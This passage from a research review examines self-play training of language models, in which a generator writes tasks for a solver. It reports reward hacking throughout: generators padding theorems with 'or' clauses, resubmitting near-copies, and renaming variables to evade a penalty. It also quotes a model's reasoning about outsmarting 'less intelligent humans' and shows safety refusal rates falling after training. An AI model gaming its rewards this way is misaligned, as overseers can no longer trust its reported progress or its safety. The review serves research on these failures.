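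To test the guide's effect, the researchers also ran the system without it, so the generator's reward depended only on the solve rate. After about four million model outputs, the generator began producing many more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove, but their conclusions had become long lists of alternatives joined by "or". Fewer than 10% of the target problems have such conclusions. Among the generated theorems, the share rose above 80% and, according to the paper, approached 100%. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the average length in the target set. With the guide, both the share and the length stayed near the target set's levels.

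An "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true, which may explain why training favoured such statements. Suppose a theorem says that a complicated equation has no solution, or that some inequality holds for every whole number, or that x² is at least 0. Proving the last part proves the whole theorem, but the solver has to find that part and will sometimes fail. Adding clauses could therefore be an easy way to reach a well-rewarded solve rate. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the solver might learn little except how to search long statements for their easiest part.

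### How much the drift cost

The system without the guide gave the solver more theorems to learn from, but the solver made less progress on the targets. Bailey and colleagues track the share of targets that the solver has proved at least once, and fit an S-shaped curve to estimate where that share would level off if training continued. The estimated ceiling was 65.5% without the guide and 67.1% with it. This 1.6-point gap is not much larger than the uncertainty in the fit, since the ceiling varies by about 1.1 points when the researchers refit the curve to random halves of the data. But the version with the guide was ahead at every point in training.

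Other versions of the system show how this loss compares with the benefit of having a generator at all.

| Version | What happened to the generated theorems | Progress on the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | None | Baseline |
| Generator trained on solve rate, without seeing the targets | Many were provable and suitably hard | No better than the baseline |
| Generator sees the targets but never trains | The solver soon mastered most of them | Better than the baseline |
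| Generator sees the targets and trains on solve rate | Long "or" statements took over | Better again |
| Generator sees the targets and trains on solve rate and the guide's grade | Stayed similar to the targets in form | Best |

Drift slowed learning in this experiment but didn't stop it, and the drifting generator still did better than one that never trained. A fixed generator can't drift through training, but the solver used up the useful theorems that generator could produce and was eventually left with little besides the original problems.

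The generator that wasn't shown the targets had the opposite problem. It produced plenty of theorems of suitable difficulty, but they didn't help the solver make progress on the 3,323 problems. A random theorem can be true, provable and moderately hard but irrelevant to what the researchers want the model to learn.

The solver's training method can also leave the generator without reward. In one version, the researchers trained the solver with CISPO, a common type of method that compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. The variety of the solver's outputs, measured by entropy, fell rapidly. Once the solver wrote nearly the same proof every time, it either proved a theorem in all eight attempts or failed in all eight. The generator isn't rewarded in either case, so the generator stopped learning. The solver's estimated ceiling was about the same as for CISPO with no generated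 theorems.

Drift of this kind may take a long time to appear. The collapse into "or" statements came after four million outputs, so a run of two million would not have shown it. A 500-step run of *Absolute Zero*, with 192 proposed tasks per step and about ten outputs per task, produces roughly one million outputs. The two systems differ too much to compare directly, but a short run without a collapse is weak evidence that a longer one would be safe.

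### Whether the guide is another score to exploit

The guide is a language model with a grading rubric, so a generator could learn to write theorems that earn good grades without being useful. In the main run, the guide's grades started high and stayed high while the generator's reward for difficulty rose. The number of targets solved kept growing, and Lean confirmed those proofs independently of the guide. This suggests that the generator was not simply learning to earn good grades.

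The low share of "or" statements is less convincing as evidence. After a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues read the generated problems, noted their flaws and wrote a rubric telling the guide to mark them down, which explicitly names "or" clauses. The guide therefore prevented a form of drift that people had already seen, which does not show that it would recognise a new one. The guide also never trains, and the researchers expect a fixed guide not to be enough for the hardest problems, because the theorems that help a solver will change as it improves. They suggest training the guide to favour theorems that soon lead to a solved target. This would tie its grades to results but add a third learner to the loop.

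After 6.3 million outputs, the main run's 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover did in four attempts at each. By eight million outputs, it had also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved in four million. The difference in outputs somewhat favours self-play in this second comparison.

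Later in the run, the solver also trained on more of the theorems written for a target as it came closer to proving that target. We would expect this if those theorems helped the solver learn to prove the target. It could also happen because the solver was improving at everything, including the target and the easier theorems around it.

### Harder tasks and learnable ones

A solve rate can fall because the tasks are getting harder or because the solver is changing. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) separated these causes by collecting 800 deduction tasks from different stages of an *Absolute Zero* run and giving them all to both the trained model and the model it had started from. The later tasks were harder and led to longer answers, so the generator had raised the difficulty. But the test can't distinguish useful difficulty from clutter,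 so the "or" theorems might also have looked like progress by this measure.

Chae and colleagues also tested whether self-play teaches a model to do anything it could not do before. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. The trained models scored higher than the original models when k was small. The original models scored slightly higher when k was large, but that difference was not statistically significant. The results suggest that training mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

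They support this with a theoretical argument. The training method only changes the probabilities of answers that the model itself produces, so an answer with zero probability can never appear, whatever tasks the generator sets. Language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, so the researchers extend the argument to very unlikely answers, whose total probability can grow only by a limited amount in one update. Small increases could still add up over thousands of updates.

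The theorem-proving experiment gives some reason to doubt that the limit matters much in practice. Bailey and colleagues found that self-play solved more of the targets than sampling large numbers of proofs in parallel. If self-play had only made the model more reliable at what it already did, parallel sampling should eventually have overtaken it. The prover practised on theorems aimed at specific unsolved problems, and it practised for much longer. Either could explain the different result.

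Chae and colleagues then changed the *Absolute Zero* reward so that it peaked at a solve rate of one half, as in R-Zero. Final accuracy fell by 2%. They conclude that the exact shape of the reward matters less than other parts of the system. Entropy fell during training under both rewards, but more slowly when the generator did not train. The falling entropy is a warning sign for longer runs, because the loss of entropy stopped the generator from learning in the Lean experiment.

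Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to measure the value of tasks more directly. They distinguish the information in a set of data from the part that a particular model can learn. For example, the outputs of the earlier number-scrambling program contain information, but a model that can't follow the program's steps can't learn any pattern from them. In self-made induction, abduction and deduction tasks, the amount of learnable information varied substantially from one round of self-play to the next. This variation is not in itself drift, but it means that steady rewards do not guarantee a steady supply of useful practice.

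### Bugs in real code and a probe for usefulness

Some generators now make tasks by damaging working software. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), by Wolf, Watts and colleagues, describes an earlier system of this kind, Self-play SWE-RL (Wei and colleagues, 2025), in which one role puts bugs into code and the other repairs them. The bug-writing role gets the highest reward when repairs succeed at an intermediate rate. The basic incentive is the same as in *Absolute Zero*, but applied to code that people wrote for other purposes.

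Wolf and colleagues built their own bug-writing generator. It works in an isolated copy of a real software project, where it can read files and run commands. A program then checks that the change applies cleanly, that the project's tests still run, that the generator has not edited them, and that at least one test that used to pass now fails. Without the rule against editing tests, the generator could produce a "bug" by breaking a test instead of the software. A bug can pass all these checks without resembling one that a programmer would make.

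Measuring the solve rate is slow for such tasks, because one repair attempt can take tens of minutes. The researchers therefore replaced the solver with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activity whether a task will be useful. They define a useful task as one that a particular solver completes in one to three of eight attempts, or in one or two of three for the slow bug repairs. They collected the solver's results once, trained the probe on them, and rewarded the generator according to the probe's predictions.

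The probes were not very accurate, scoring between 59% and 66% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. But they roughly doubled the share of useful tasks in coding, which the researchers confirmed by running the actual solver on the resulting tasks. In projects that neither the probe nor the generator had seen in training, the share of useful bugs rose from 9.8% to 19.6%.

The coding tasks also became much less varied. The table shows the results for induction tasks aimed at two sizes of solver. In the last column, the generator's reward was the lower of two probes' predictions, which makes one probe's mistakes harder to exploit.

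| | Before training | One probe | Lower of two probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful tasks, 3-billion-parameter solver | 10% | 20% | 17% |
| Tasks on the most common topic | 32% | 74% | 69% |
| Useful tasks, 7-billion-parameter solver | 5% | 13% | 10% |
| Tasks on the most common topic | 29% | 67% | 54% |

Nearly three quarters of the tasks for the smaller solver ended up being about sorting things into order. The generator had apparently found a topic where it could easily get high predictions from the probe, and where those predictions were often correct. Nothing in the reward discouraged it from staying there. The rise in useful tasks shows that it was not merely exploiting the probe's errors. But for mathematics problems aimed at the larger solver, the share on the most common topic fell from 61% to 52%.

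To guard against exploitation, Wolf and colleagues designed the probe from the start to read the activity of a frozen model, so the generator can raise its reward only by changing the task it writes. To correct the probe's errors, they also tried training an additional probe on valid tasks that the first had wrongly rated as useful. In a small test, this kept most of the gain without the collapse in variety.

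A perfectly accurate probe would still predict only a solve rate. A solver guessing among four outputs succeeds on a quarter of attempts, and the task would count as useful about 79% of the time, though the solver can't improve at it. The experiments also never trained the solver on the new tasks. They show that a prediction that takes little compute can steer a generator towards a chosen difficulty, but not whether a solver would learn more from the resulting tasks.

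### Rewarding tasks for where they move the solver

Two tasks with the same solve rate can teach different things. *CompassPlay* tries to tell them apart by estimating what the solver would learn from each. The estimate uses gradients. A gradient says how a model's error on some solution would change with a slight change to each weight, and training uses it to decide which way to adjust the weights. The method computes one gradient for a candidate task with a correct solution, and another for a set of reference problems that represent what the researchers want the solver to learn. The generator's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

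reward = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖),

where g is the candidate's gradient and g_ref is the average gradient for the reference problems. The reward is 1 if training on the task would move the weights in exactly the direction that helps with the reference problems, 0 if the two directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposed. Tasks that the solver always or never gets right do not qualify for this reward. The guessing task would probably score close to zero, since learning one scrambled answer should not help with anything else.

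Dividing by the sizes of the gradients prevents a task from scoring higher just because its gradient is larger. In one pair of runs, accuracy under the undivided score peaked partway through training and then declined. Accuracy under the divided score, which is a cosine, was 2.3 points higher on coding and 3.0 points higher on mathematics, averaged over the last quarter of training.

A more direct approach is to train a copy of the solver on the tasks and measure whether it improves. The SOAR system does this for groups of tasks. *CompassPlay* reports that 20 steps of its reconstruction of SOAR took 109 GPU hours, compared with 95 for 200 steps of its own method. The gradient comparison approximates measured improvement with less computation, but it is accurate only for small training steps.

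In the coding experiment, the tasks were still programs, but the reference set consisted of 32 mathematics problems that the generator never saw. Over three runs, average scores with the new reward were 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% with the *Absolute Zero* reward. The new reward takes longer to compute, and when both methods had the same computing budget, the leads shrank to about 1.0 and 0.7 points. The improvement is plausible but modest, and the mathematics results varied considerably between runs.

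The Lean experiment used the same 3,323 targets as Bailey and colleagues, and the generator learned to exploit a flaw in the new reward. It received a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one based on it. There was no separate reference set, so the reward compared the new theorem's gradient with the gradient for the original theorem's proof, and the surest way to make the two match was to resubmit the original. By round 75, 96% of the qualifying theorems were close copies of the originals. At round 39, 77.5% were identical to the original apart from the names of theorems and variables, compared with 0.3% under a plain solve-rate reward.

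The researchers then multiplied the reward by one minus the share of words and symbols that the two theorems have in common. Close copies stayed below 0.5% for most of the run. A generator can evade this penalty by changing names, which reduces the overlap without changing the mathematics. At round 40, 1.5% of theorems overlapped heavily with the original as written, but 4.5% were near-copies once the researchers standardised the names. The generator had not exploited this weakness on a large scale by then.

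With the repair, *CompassPlay* solved 2,031 targets in 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 for the plain solve-rate reward, and it reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding the solve rate. Each of these results comes from one run. Even the version that mostly copied solved about three more targets on average than the solve-rate version, though this difference could be due to chance. Copying may therefore have wasted practice without doing much harm.

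Lean correctly accepted the proofs of the renamed theorems. A sound check can establish that an answer is correct, but whether the task was worth solving depends on what the solver already knows and what people want it to learn. The more successful methods took some of that information from outside the loop: a list of unsolved problems, a rubric based on flaws that people had seen, or 32 mathematics problems that the generator could not copy. When the reference was a theorem in the generator's own prompt, the same kind of reward led the generator to fill the curriculum with copies.

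## Language models that also mark the answers, and what a task filter does

Python can check a program's output, but it cannot mark a geometry word problem or judge whether an essay is good. Loops that train on tasks that Python cannot mark use a language model instead, often the same one they are training. The generator's choice of questions then affects both what the solver practises and how often the marks are right.

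### How R-Zero works without an answer key

R-Zero starts with two copies of one model, a generator and a solver, and repeats three steps:

1. The generator trains for five steps against a frozen solver. Its prompt asks for new competition-style problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The generator earns most when half of the solver's ten answers match the pseudo-label, and it loses reward for repetitive wording.
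2. The generator writes 8,000 problems. The filter keeps those where three to seven of the solver's ten answers match the label.
3. The solver trains for 15 steps on the remaining problems, earning 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

Huang and colleagues tracked each solver's average score on seven outside mathematics tests.

| Model size (parameters) | Start | Step 15 | Step 30 | Step 45 | Step 60 |
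|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4 billion | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. The larger models improved for longer, but the 4-billion-parameter model then lost more than a third of its gain between steps 45 and 60. All three models still finished well above where they started.

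Training the generator helped the smaller model more. Problems from an untrained generator raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average by 2.4 points, and training the generator added another 4.9. For an 8-billion-parameter model, problems from the untrained generator raised the average by 3.5 points, and training added another 1.6.

The repetition penalty and the task filter both helped. Without the penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average fell from 49.07 to 45.76. Without the filter, it fell to 47.35, and the average on general reasoning tests fell further, from 31.15 to 26.69, almost the same as the 26.34 the model scored before any training.

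### Why the pseudo-labels get worse

To estimate how many pseudo-labels were right, Huang and colleagues took 200 problems from each of the first three rounds and treated the answers of a stronger model, GPT-4o, as correct. Label accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. In a separate check with Google's Gemini as the reference, accuracy was lower, falling from 71% in the first round to 49% in the third and 42% in the fourth. The two checks differ by 14 points on the third round, so the true accuracy is uncertain, but both show a steep decline.

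Harder problems explain part of it, since their correct answer is less likely to be the most popular one. The solver saved after the first round gave the same answer as GPT-4o on 59% of that round's problems but only 47% of the third round's. But the same drop would appear if the problems had become less clear.

The scoring rule also favours problems with unreliable labels. When nine answers in ten agree, the label is probably right, but the generator earns only 0.2 and the filter discards the problem. The generator earns far more if the solver answers correctly on 40% of its attempts and makes one particular mistake on 50%. The vote will then usually mark the mistake as correct, and training will make it more common.

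Ambiguity can produce the same split. Consider a problem about a gardener who plants a tree every 10 metres along a 100-metre path. If the problem includes the words "with a tree at both ends", the answer is 11. A solver that gets this right 95% of the time gives the generator an average reward of 0.10, and the filter keeps the problem about 1% of the time. Without those words, the solver might answer 10 on half its attempts and 11 on the rest. The generator's average reward then rises to 0.75, and the filter keeps the problem 89% of the time, with a label that is equally likely to be 10 or 11.

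Huang and colleagues argue that the filter also removes ambiguous problems, because low agreement often means that a question is badly posed. This works when answers scatter widely, but a question with two natural readings falls in the middle of the range the filter keeps. The study does not measure how many of R-Zero's problems were ambiguous, so the example shows an incentive to produce such problems but not how common they are.

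In a related setting, Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, had human raters check the labels for 500 questions that models had written about images. The raters found that 24% of the majority-vote labels were wrong, as were 18% of the labels from a judging model. In the paper's alternative method, the model describes each image as a structured record, such as a table of a chart's values. Fixed programs then write a question from the record and compute its answer, and the raters judged 94% of those answers correct. However, people have to write the question templates, so the model can only practise the kinds of question they thought to include.

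Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels were the main cause of R-Zero's decline. At each step, label accuracy was similar for all three model sizes, yet the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the largest kept improving until only 49% were. They suspect that training on self-made data reduced variety or amplified the model's own biases. Their comparison shows that models don't all start to fail at the same level of label accuracy, but label errors could still be the cause, because larger models may tolerate more of them. Rerunning the later rounds with corrected labels would be a more direct test.

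### Seven runs with and without a filter

R-Zero's filter uses the same kind of vote that produces the labels, so it can't detect a mistake that most of the answers share. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested a filter with independent information, namely whether a program actually runs. One model writes short Python functions with inputs and then predicts what they print, as in the deduction tasks of *Absolute Zero*. The researchers varied three parts of the loop:

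- **The generator's reward** is always 1 minus the solver's success rate. The truth-checked version compares the solver's answers with Python's real output, and the unchecked version compares them with whatever output the generator claims.
- **The solver's reward** is either 1 for matching Python's output or the share of 16 answers that agree with one another.
- **The filter** either admits only programs that run and give the same output twice, or is switched off so that any response in a readable format gets in.

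They repeated the runs in a small language they invented, which the model could not have learned beforehand. It has two whole-number variables and 15 operators, such as ADD and MAX. An expression such as MAX(x, ADD(y, 2)) has exactly one value for any x and y. The table shows the share of test questions the solver got right after training. Before training, that share was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language.

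| Generator's reward | Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Truth | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Truth | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Truth | Truth | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | Truth | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Truth | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

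In Python, the solver learned in every run with the filter and failed almost completely in every run without it. With the filter on, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself did nearly as well as one whose answers Python marked.

Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between reward and true accuracy for the solvers rewarded for agreement. Without the filter, this gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps. By then, the solver was giving the same wrong answer on all 16 attempts and earning full reward. Since no attempt earned more than the average reward, training could not move the solver away from that answer.

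The truth-checked solvers failed for a different reason. Without the filter, the training tasks filled up with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or how Python displays decimals, so a well-reasoned answer could still be marked wrong. This explains why the solvers stopped learning, but it is less clear why they fell from 0.14 to almost zero. One might expect an uninformative reward to leave them roughly where they were.

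Counterintuitively, when the solver was rewarded for agreement and the filter was off, the Python run collapsed faster with a truth-checked generator than with an unchecked one. Pu and colleagues suggest that checking the generator leads it to write clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver most easily comes to agree with itself. But they also argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the first explanation. In the small language, the run with the truth-checked generator ended with higher accuracy than the run with the unchecked one, 0.38 compared with 0.18. The faster collapse is therefore a finding about Python only, and it still needs an explanation.

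### Where the general claim fails

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability and that no reward they tested is enough without one. An exception in their table is the small language, where solvers rewarded for the true answer stayed near their starting accuracy without the filter, at 0.50 and 0.58. The researchers explain that this language cannot produce an ambiguous output, so it already does what the filter would do.

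That explanation is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. A truthful reward failed in a language where some programs have no single answer, but worked in one where every accepted program has exactly one. The truth-checked solver seems to need a well-defined answer for each task, and a filter is one way to provide it.

Ambiguity cannot explain the other failures in the small language, in which solvers rewarded for agreement fell to 0.38 and 0.18. The reward itself contributed to those failures. The filter prevented them, but the experiment does not fully explain how.

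The benefits of training in the small language are also uncertain. Each figure comes from 150 test questions, so the margin of error is about 8 points either way. The fall to 0.18 is far too large to be chance, but the rise from 0.53 to between 0.60 and 0.63 could be partly chance. All the runs used one 4-billion-parameter model, and the paper reports no repeats with different random seeds.

### How much leakage a filter can tolerate

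The researchers then took the version in which both rewards were unchecked and made its filter leaky, trying seven leak rates. At a leak rate of 20%, the filter wrongly admits a fifth of the programs that fail its check.

The training data showed problems at much lower leak rates than the test scores did. Raising the leak from zero to 5% increased the gap between agreement and truth from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy at predicting Python output barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

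A broader test would not have shown the collapse. Pu and colleagues also averaged scores over a mixture of tasks, some unlike the training tasks. At a 40% leak, this average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, even though the solver could no longer do the task it had practised. The average fell below its starting value only at a 70% leak.

These thresholds may not apply to other setups, because the leak rate is a share of the rejected programs, and the share of bad tasks in training also depends on how many bad programs the generator writes. The thresholds may also be imprecise. In another run, the researchers trained with a strict filter for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. Accuracy later dropped to 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict filter at the same step. Yet a run with a 5% leak from the start had ended at 0.668. Either a late leak does more harm than an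 early one or results vary a lot between runs, and single runs are not enough to tell which.

Even with a strict filter, the curriculum eventually stalled. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the generator's outputs entered the task pool. In the fully truth-checked run, the solver learned quickly for 160 steps, improved slowly on old tasks until about step 440, and then stopped improving. Loosening the filter did not help, because it mostly rejected tasks for their difficulty, not for failing to run. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

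### Problems that look different but aren't

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares the wording of problems within one batch. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found that the penalty kept falling during training, which would suggest growing variety, while two broader measures of repetition rose. The generator was returning to problems from earlier rounds and writing differently worded problems that needed almost the same solution. For example, a puzzle about counting chickens and rabbits from their legs can become one about counting vehicles from their wheels.

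Longer questions can also hide a loss of variety. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, measured the variety of two-word sequences in R-Zero's questions. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps and then recovered. The researchers attribute the recovery to length, because the questions were also becoming much longer and longer texts contain more different word pairs. They also argue that the later questions were harder mainly because they were wordier, although the curves show only that length and difficulty rose together.

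Li and colleagues address this by comparing the solutions. A separate 7-billion-parameter coding model turns each question into a short program, replacing things like apples with variables. An encoder then converts the program to a list of numbers, so that similar procedures are close together. The generator loses reward if a new question is close to any single earlier question or to the earlier questions on average. In addition, 30% of the questions the solver practises on come from previous rounds.

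After three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter solver averaged 50.68 on the mathematics tests, compared with 49.07 for R-Zero. It kept improving, to 52.59 after five rounds. The labels still came from majority votes, so this result supports the suspicion that lost variety contributed to R-Zero's decline. It doesn't establish that, because practising old questions could have prevented the decline by itself.

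*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) goes further and calls the narrowing of the curriculum the primary way these systems fail. Its method, Prism, divides possible questions into clusters by meaning before training and rewards the generator for covering them across rounds. It also rebuilds the generator from the latest solver each round, so that the generator's abilities keep up with the solver's. Because the clusters are fixed in advance, the reward consistently encourages variety, but only in the ways that the clusters distinguish.

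### Documents and human examples as anchors

Other researchers bring in material that neither learner wrote. The table compares their methods by their average score on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning, so its figures for R-Zero differ from those above.

| Method | Outside material | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
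| SPICE, original results | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| SPICE, later rerun | Documents | 50.2 | 53.9 |
| R-Few | About 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few | About 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| DARC | 20,000 documents | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| Training on a full human dataset | 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

In SPICE, the generator reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in the text. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the document's answer replaces the majority vote, and the generator's reward for a valid question is

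exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02),

where v is the variance of the solver's results. If each answer counts as right or wrong, v is p(1 − p), so the reward is 1 when half the answers are right and about 0.28 when one in ten is. Documents supply variety that neither learner controls, somewhat as dice do in backgammon. They also give the answers a basis outside the model, as long as the generator reads the text correctly and asks a clear question. Choosing the documents becomes part of designing the curriculum. When another team reran SPICE with its own prompts and documents, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.5 points lower than in the original results.

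Yu and colleagues' method, R-Few, uses a small sample of human-written questions with answers. The generator receives zero to five of these examples before writing each question, and the solver trains on both human and generated questions. Question length and variety stayed steady, unlike in R-Zero. Examples from one subject generally helped most on tests in that subject, which gave the researchers some control over the curriculum's direction. A narrow set of examples could presumably narrow the curriculum too.

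How the human examples raised the scores is less clear. They may have kept the generator's questions varied, or the solver may have learned directly from the human answers. Leaving the generator untrained lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 71.0 to 68.0, so training the generator helped. But the researchers never tested removing the human examples from the solver's training alone, which would have separated the two explanations.

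### Ending the feedback loop

Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, trace the instability to the loop itself. Suppose the solver solves problems of difficulty 50 about half the time, and the generator is writing problems at 52. These are slightly too hard, so training pushes the generator towards easier ones. Meanwhile the solver improves to 55. Problems at 52 are now too easy, so the generator has moved in the wrong direction. Fan and colleagues prove that, in a simple model, this reversal happens whenever the solver improves by more than the initial gap between its level and the difficulty of the problems.

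Their rerun of R-Zero showed swings of this kind. The third round's problems were harder than the earlier ones, the fourth round's were easier for every saved solver, and the fifth round's were harder again. This pattern fits the theory, but one rerun is not enough to show that the theory explains it.

DARC trains the generator first and then the solver. The generator is given a document and a target difficulty, such as a 20% success rate, and its reward is higher the closer a fixed solver's success rate is to the target. A judging model checks that each question relates to its document, and questions that fail get a reward of −1. Once its training ends, the generator writes the full set of questions, and the solver trains on them from easy to hard. A copy of the solver that can read the source document votes on the answer to each question, and the result is used as the label for the solver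 in training, which sees only the question.

The document improved the labels less than one might expect. Fan and colleagues found that when the 4-billion-parameter model's results with and without the document differed, the result with the document was better in only 50.9% of cases overall, and in 39.2% when the document was long. Even so, replacing the document-based labels with ordinary majority votes lowered the mathematics average by 1.7 points.

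Once the generator stops training, it no longer adapts its tasks to the solver. This prevents the two from pushing each other off course, but the generator also cannot respond to a weakness that appears later. In these experiments, adapting to a particular solver seems to have mattered little. Questions written for the 4-billion-parameter model raised the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics average to 70.9, compared with 71.1 for questions written for the larger model. A fixed set of questions might not be enough in a much longer run, since the solver would eventually master it.

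### When a model judges the answers

Some loops replace votes and documents with a judge that reads and scores each answer. This allows training on open-ended tasks, but the judge can also drift.

In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a single 3-billion-parameter model as generator, solver and judge. The judge scores answers and questions from 1 to 10 according to written rules. An answer with any factual or logical error can score at most 3. The generator earns reward for questions that the judge rates as good and the solver answers badly. A filter admits only questions with a quality score of at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

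The judge earns reward only for writing its score in the correct format, so a judge that gave every answer 10 would receive full reward. Nothing in its training ties its scores to whether the answers are correct, and because it shares weights with the solver, it may make the same mistakes.

The loop still raised the model's average over 22 tests from 55.3 to 59.9 in its best version, which started with 967 human-written questions but no answers. Removing the quality filter lowered the average to 56.2. Nearly all of that loss came on tests unlike the starting questions, where the average fell from 44.0 to 33.1, below the untrained model's 41.3. On tests that resembled the starting questions, the average dropped by one point.

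Chen and colleagues rely on the judge's quality score to discourage unsolvable or ambiguous questions. They also warn that poor prompts can lead the generator to propose only open-ended writing tasks, after which performance falls on most tests. That would be drift, and a judge might still accept each task individually.

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) train the judge as well, because they worry that a solver can learn only the distinctions its judge can make. Each round, they update the judge with pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. In half the pairs, the solver's answer should be better than the generator's, since only the solver has practised answering. In the other half, an answer assembled from smaller subtasks should be better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

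These assumptions were not always right. Chu and colleagues asked an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, to compare the answers. The solver's answers beat the generator's in 88% of comparisons in the first round and about 66% later. The assembled answers won only 21% of their comparisons in the first round, first won more than half in the fourth, and later won 70% to 80%. So only slightly more than half of the judge's training pairs were labelled correctly in the first round.

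The judge's accuracy nevertheless rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on difficult pairs in an independent test, where the worse answer has the more polished style. This is evidence against one kind of evaluator exploitation, because a solver that learned only to sound polished should fool such a judge less often.

With the trained judge, the 4-billion-parameter solver improved through all ten rounds. With a frozen judge, it levelled off after about three.

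| | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero, best round | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| *J-Zero* with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| *J-Zero* with a trained judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Training the judge helped, but the method achieved more than half of the total gain on both kinds of task with the judge frozen. The frozen judge was an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained by other researchers on a large collection of preferences. The method's name refers to "zero data" because the loop needs no further examples, but it still relies on the earlier human and AI judgements used to train the judge. These are the method's main outside anchor, and the work of collecting them and training the judge is easy to overlook because others had already done it.

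Other language models also graded the open-ended tests, so some of the improvement on those tests may reflect a style that such models tend to score highly. The gains were much smaller outside the Qwen family. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as both generator and solver, *J-Zero* added 1.9 points on tasks with checkable answers and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

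## Safety tests of models trained on their own tasks

A model may change in ways that mathematics and coding scores don't measure. *Absolute Zero* raised this concern after one of its models produced troubling passages in its written reasoning.

### The "uh-oh moment"

The paper quotes one of these passages, from training step 132 of a run that started with Llama-3.1-8B, and calls it the "uh-oh moment". In it, the model plans an absurdly convoluted Python function and writes that the aim is to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent ...".

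The paper does not label the model's role, but the passage almost certainly comes from the generator, because the model is planning a program whose output is hard to deduce from its input, as the prompt for writing deduction tasks instructs. The prompt also describes the task as an "I.Q. test" for a test subject and lists difficulty and creativity among its criteria. The talk of outsmarting people is therefore close to the instructions, but the model added the contempt for "less intelligent humans" itself.

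One such passage is weak evidence about the model's goals. The evidence would be stronger if similar passages became more common during training, appeared under prompts that gave no reason for them, or accompanied a change in behaviour. *Absolute Zero* mentions several instances but gives no count and does not compare them with what the original Llama model writes under the same prompt. This model's reasoning was also erratic on harmless subjects. In another printed example, it states that a variable contains "codecandide", a word found nowhere in the program, and still gives the right answer. Training could also make grandiose passages more common by accident, because it reinforces all the text that led up to a well-rewarded task, including text that did not help.

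### Safety scores before and after self-play

A better test compares many responses from before and after training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) did this for four published *Absolute Zero* models, which had started as Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. Two of the starting models were general-purpose and two specialised in code. None had been trained to act as an assistant, but all of them already handled many harmful requests safely.

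The researchers used four collections of harmful requests:

- HarmBench has 400 requests, and a classifier marks each response safe or unsafe.
- HEx-PHI has 300. A judging model scores each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for full compliance, counts as unsafe.
- SALAD-Bench has about 21,300, which its own evaluator model marks.
- RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for malicious software. Here the score is the share that the model clearly refuses.

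The table gives the percentage of safe responses, or of refusals for RedCode-Gen, before and after self-play.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Code, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
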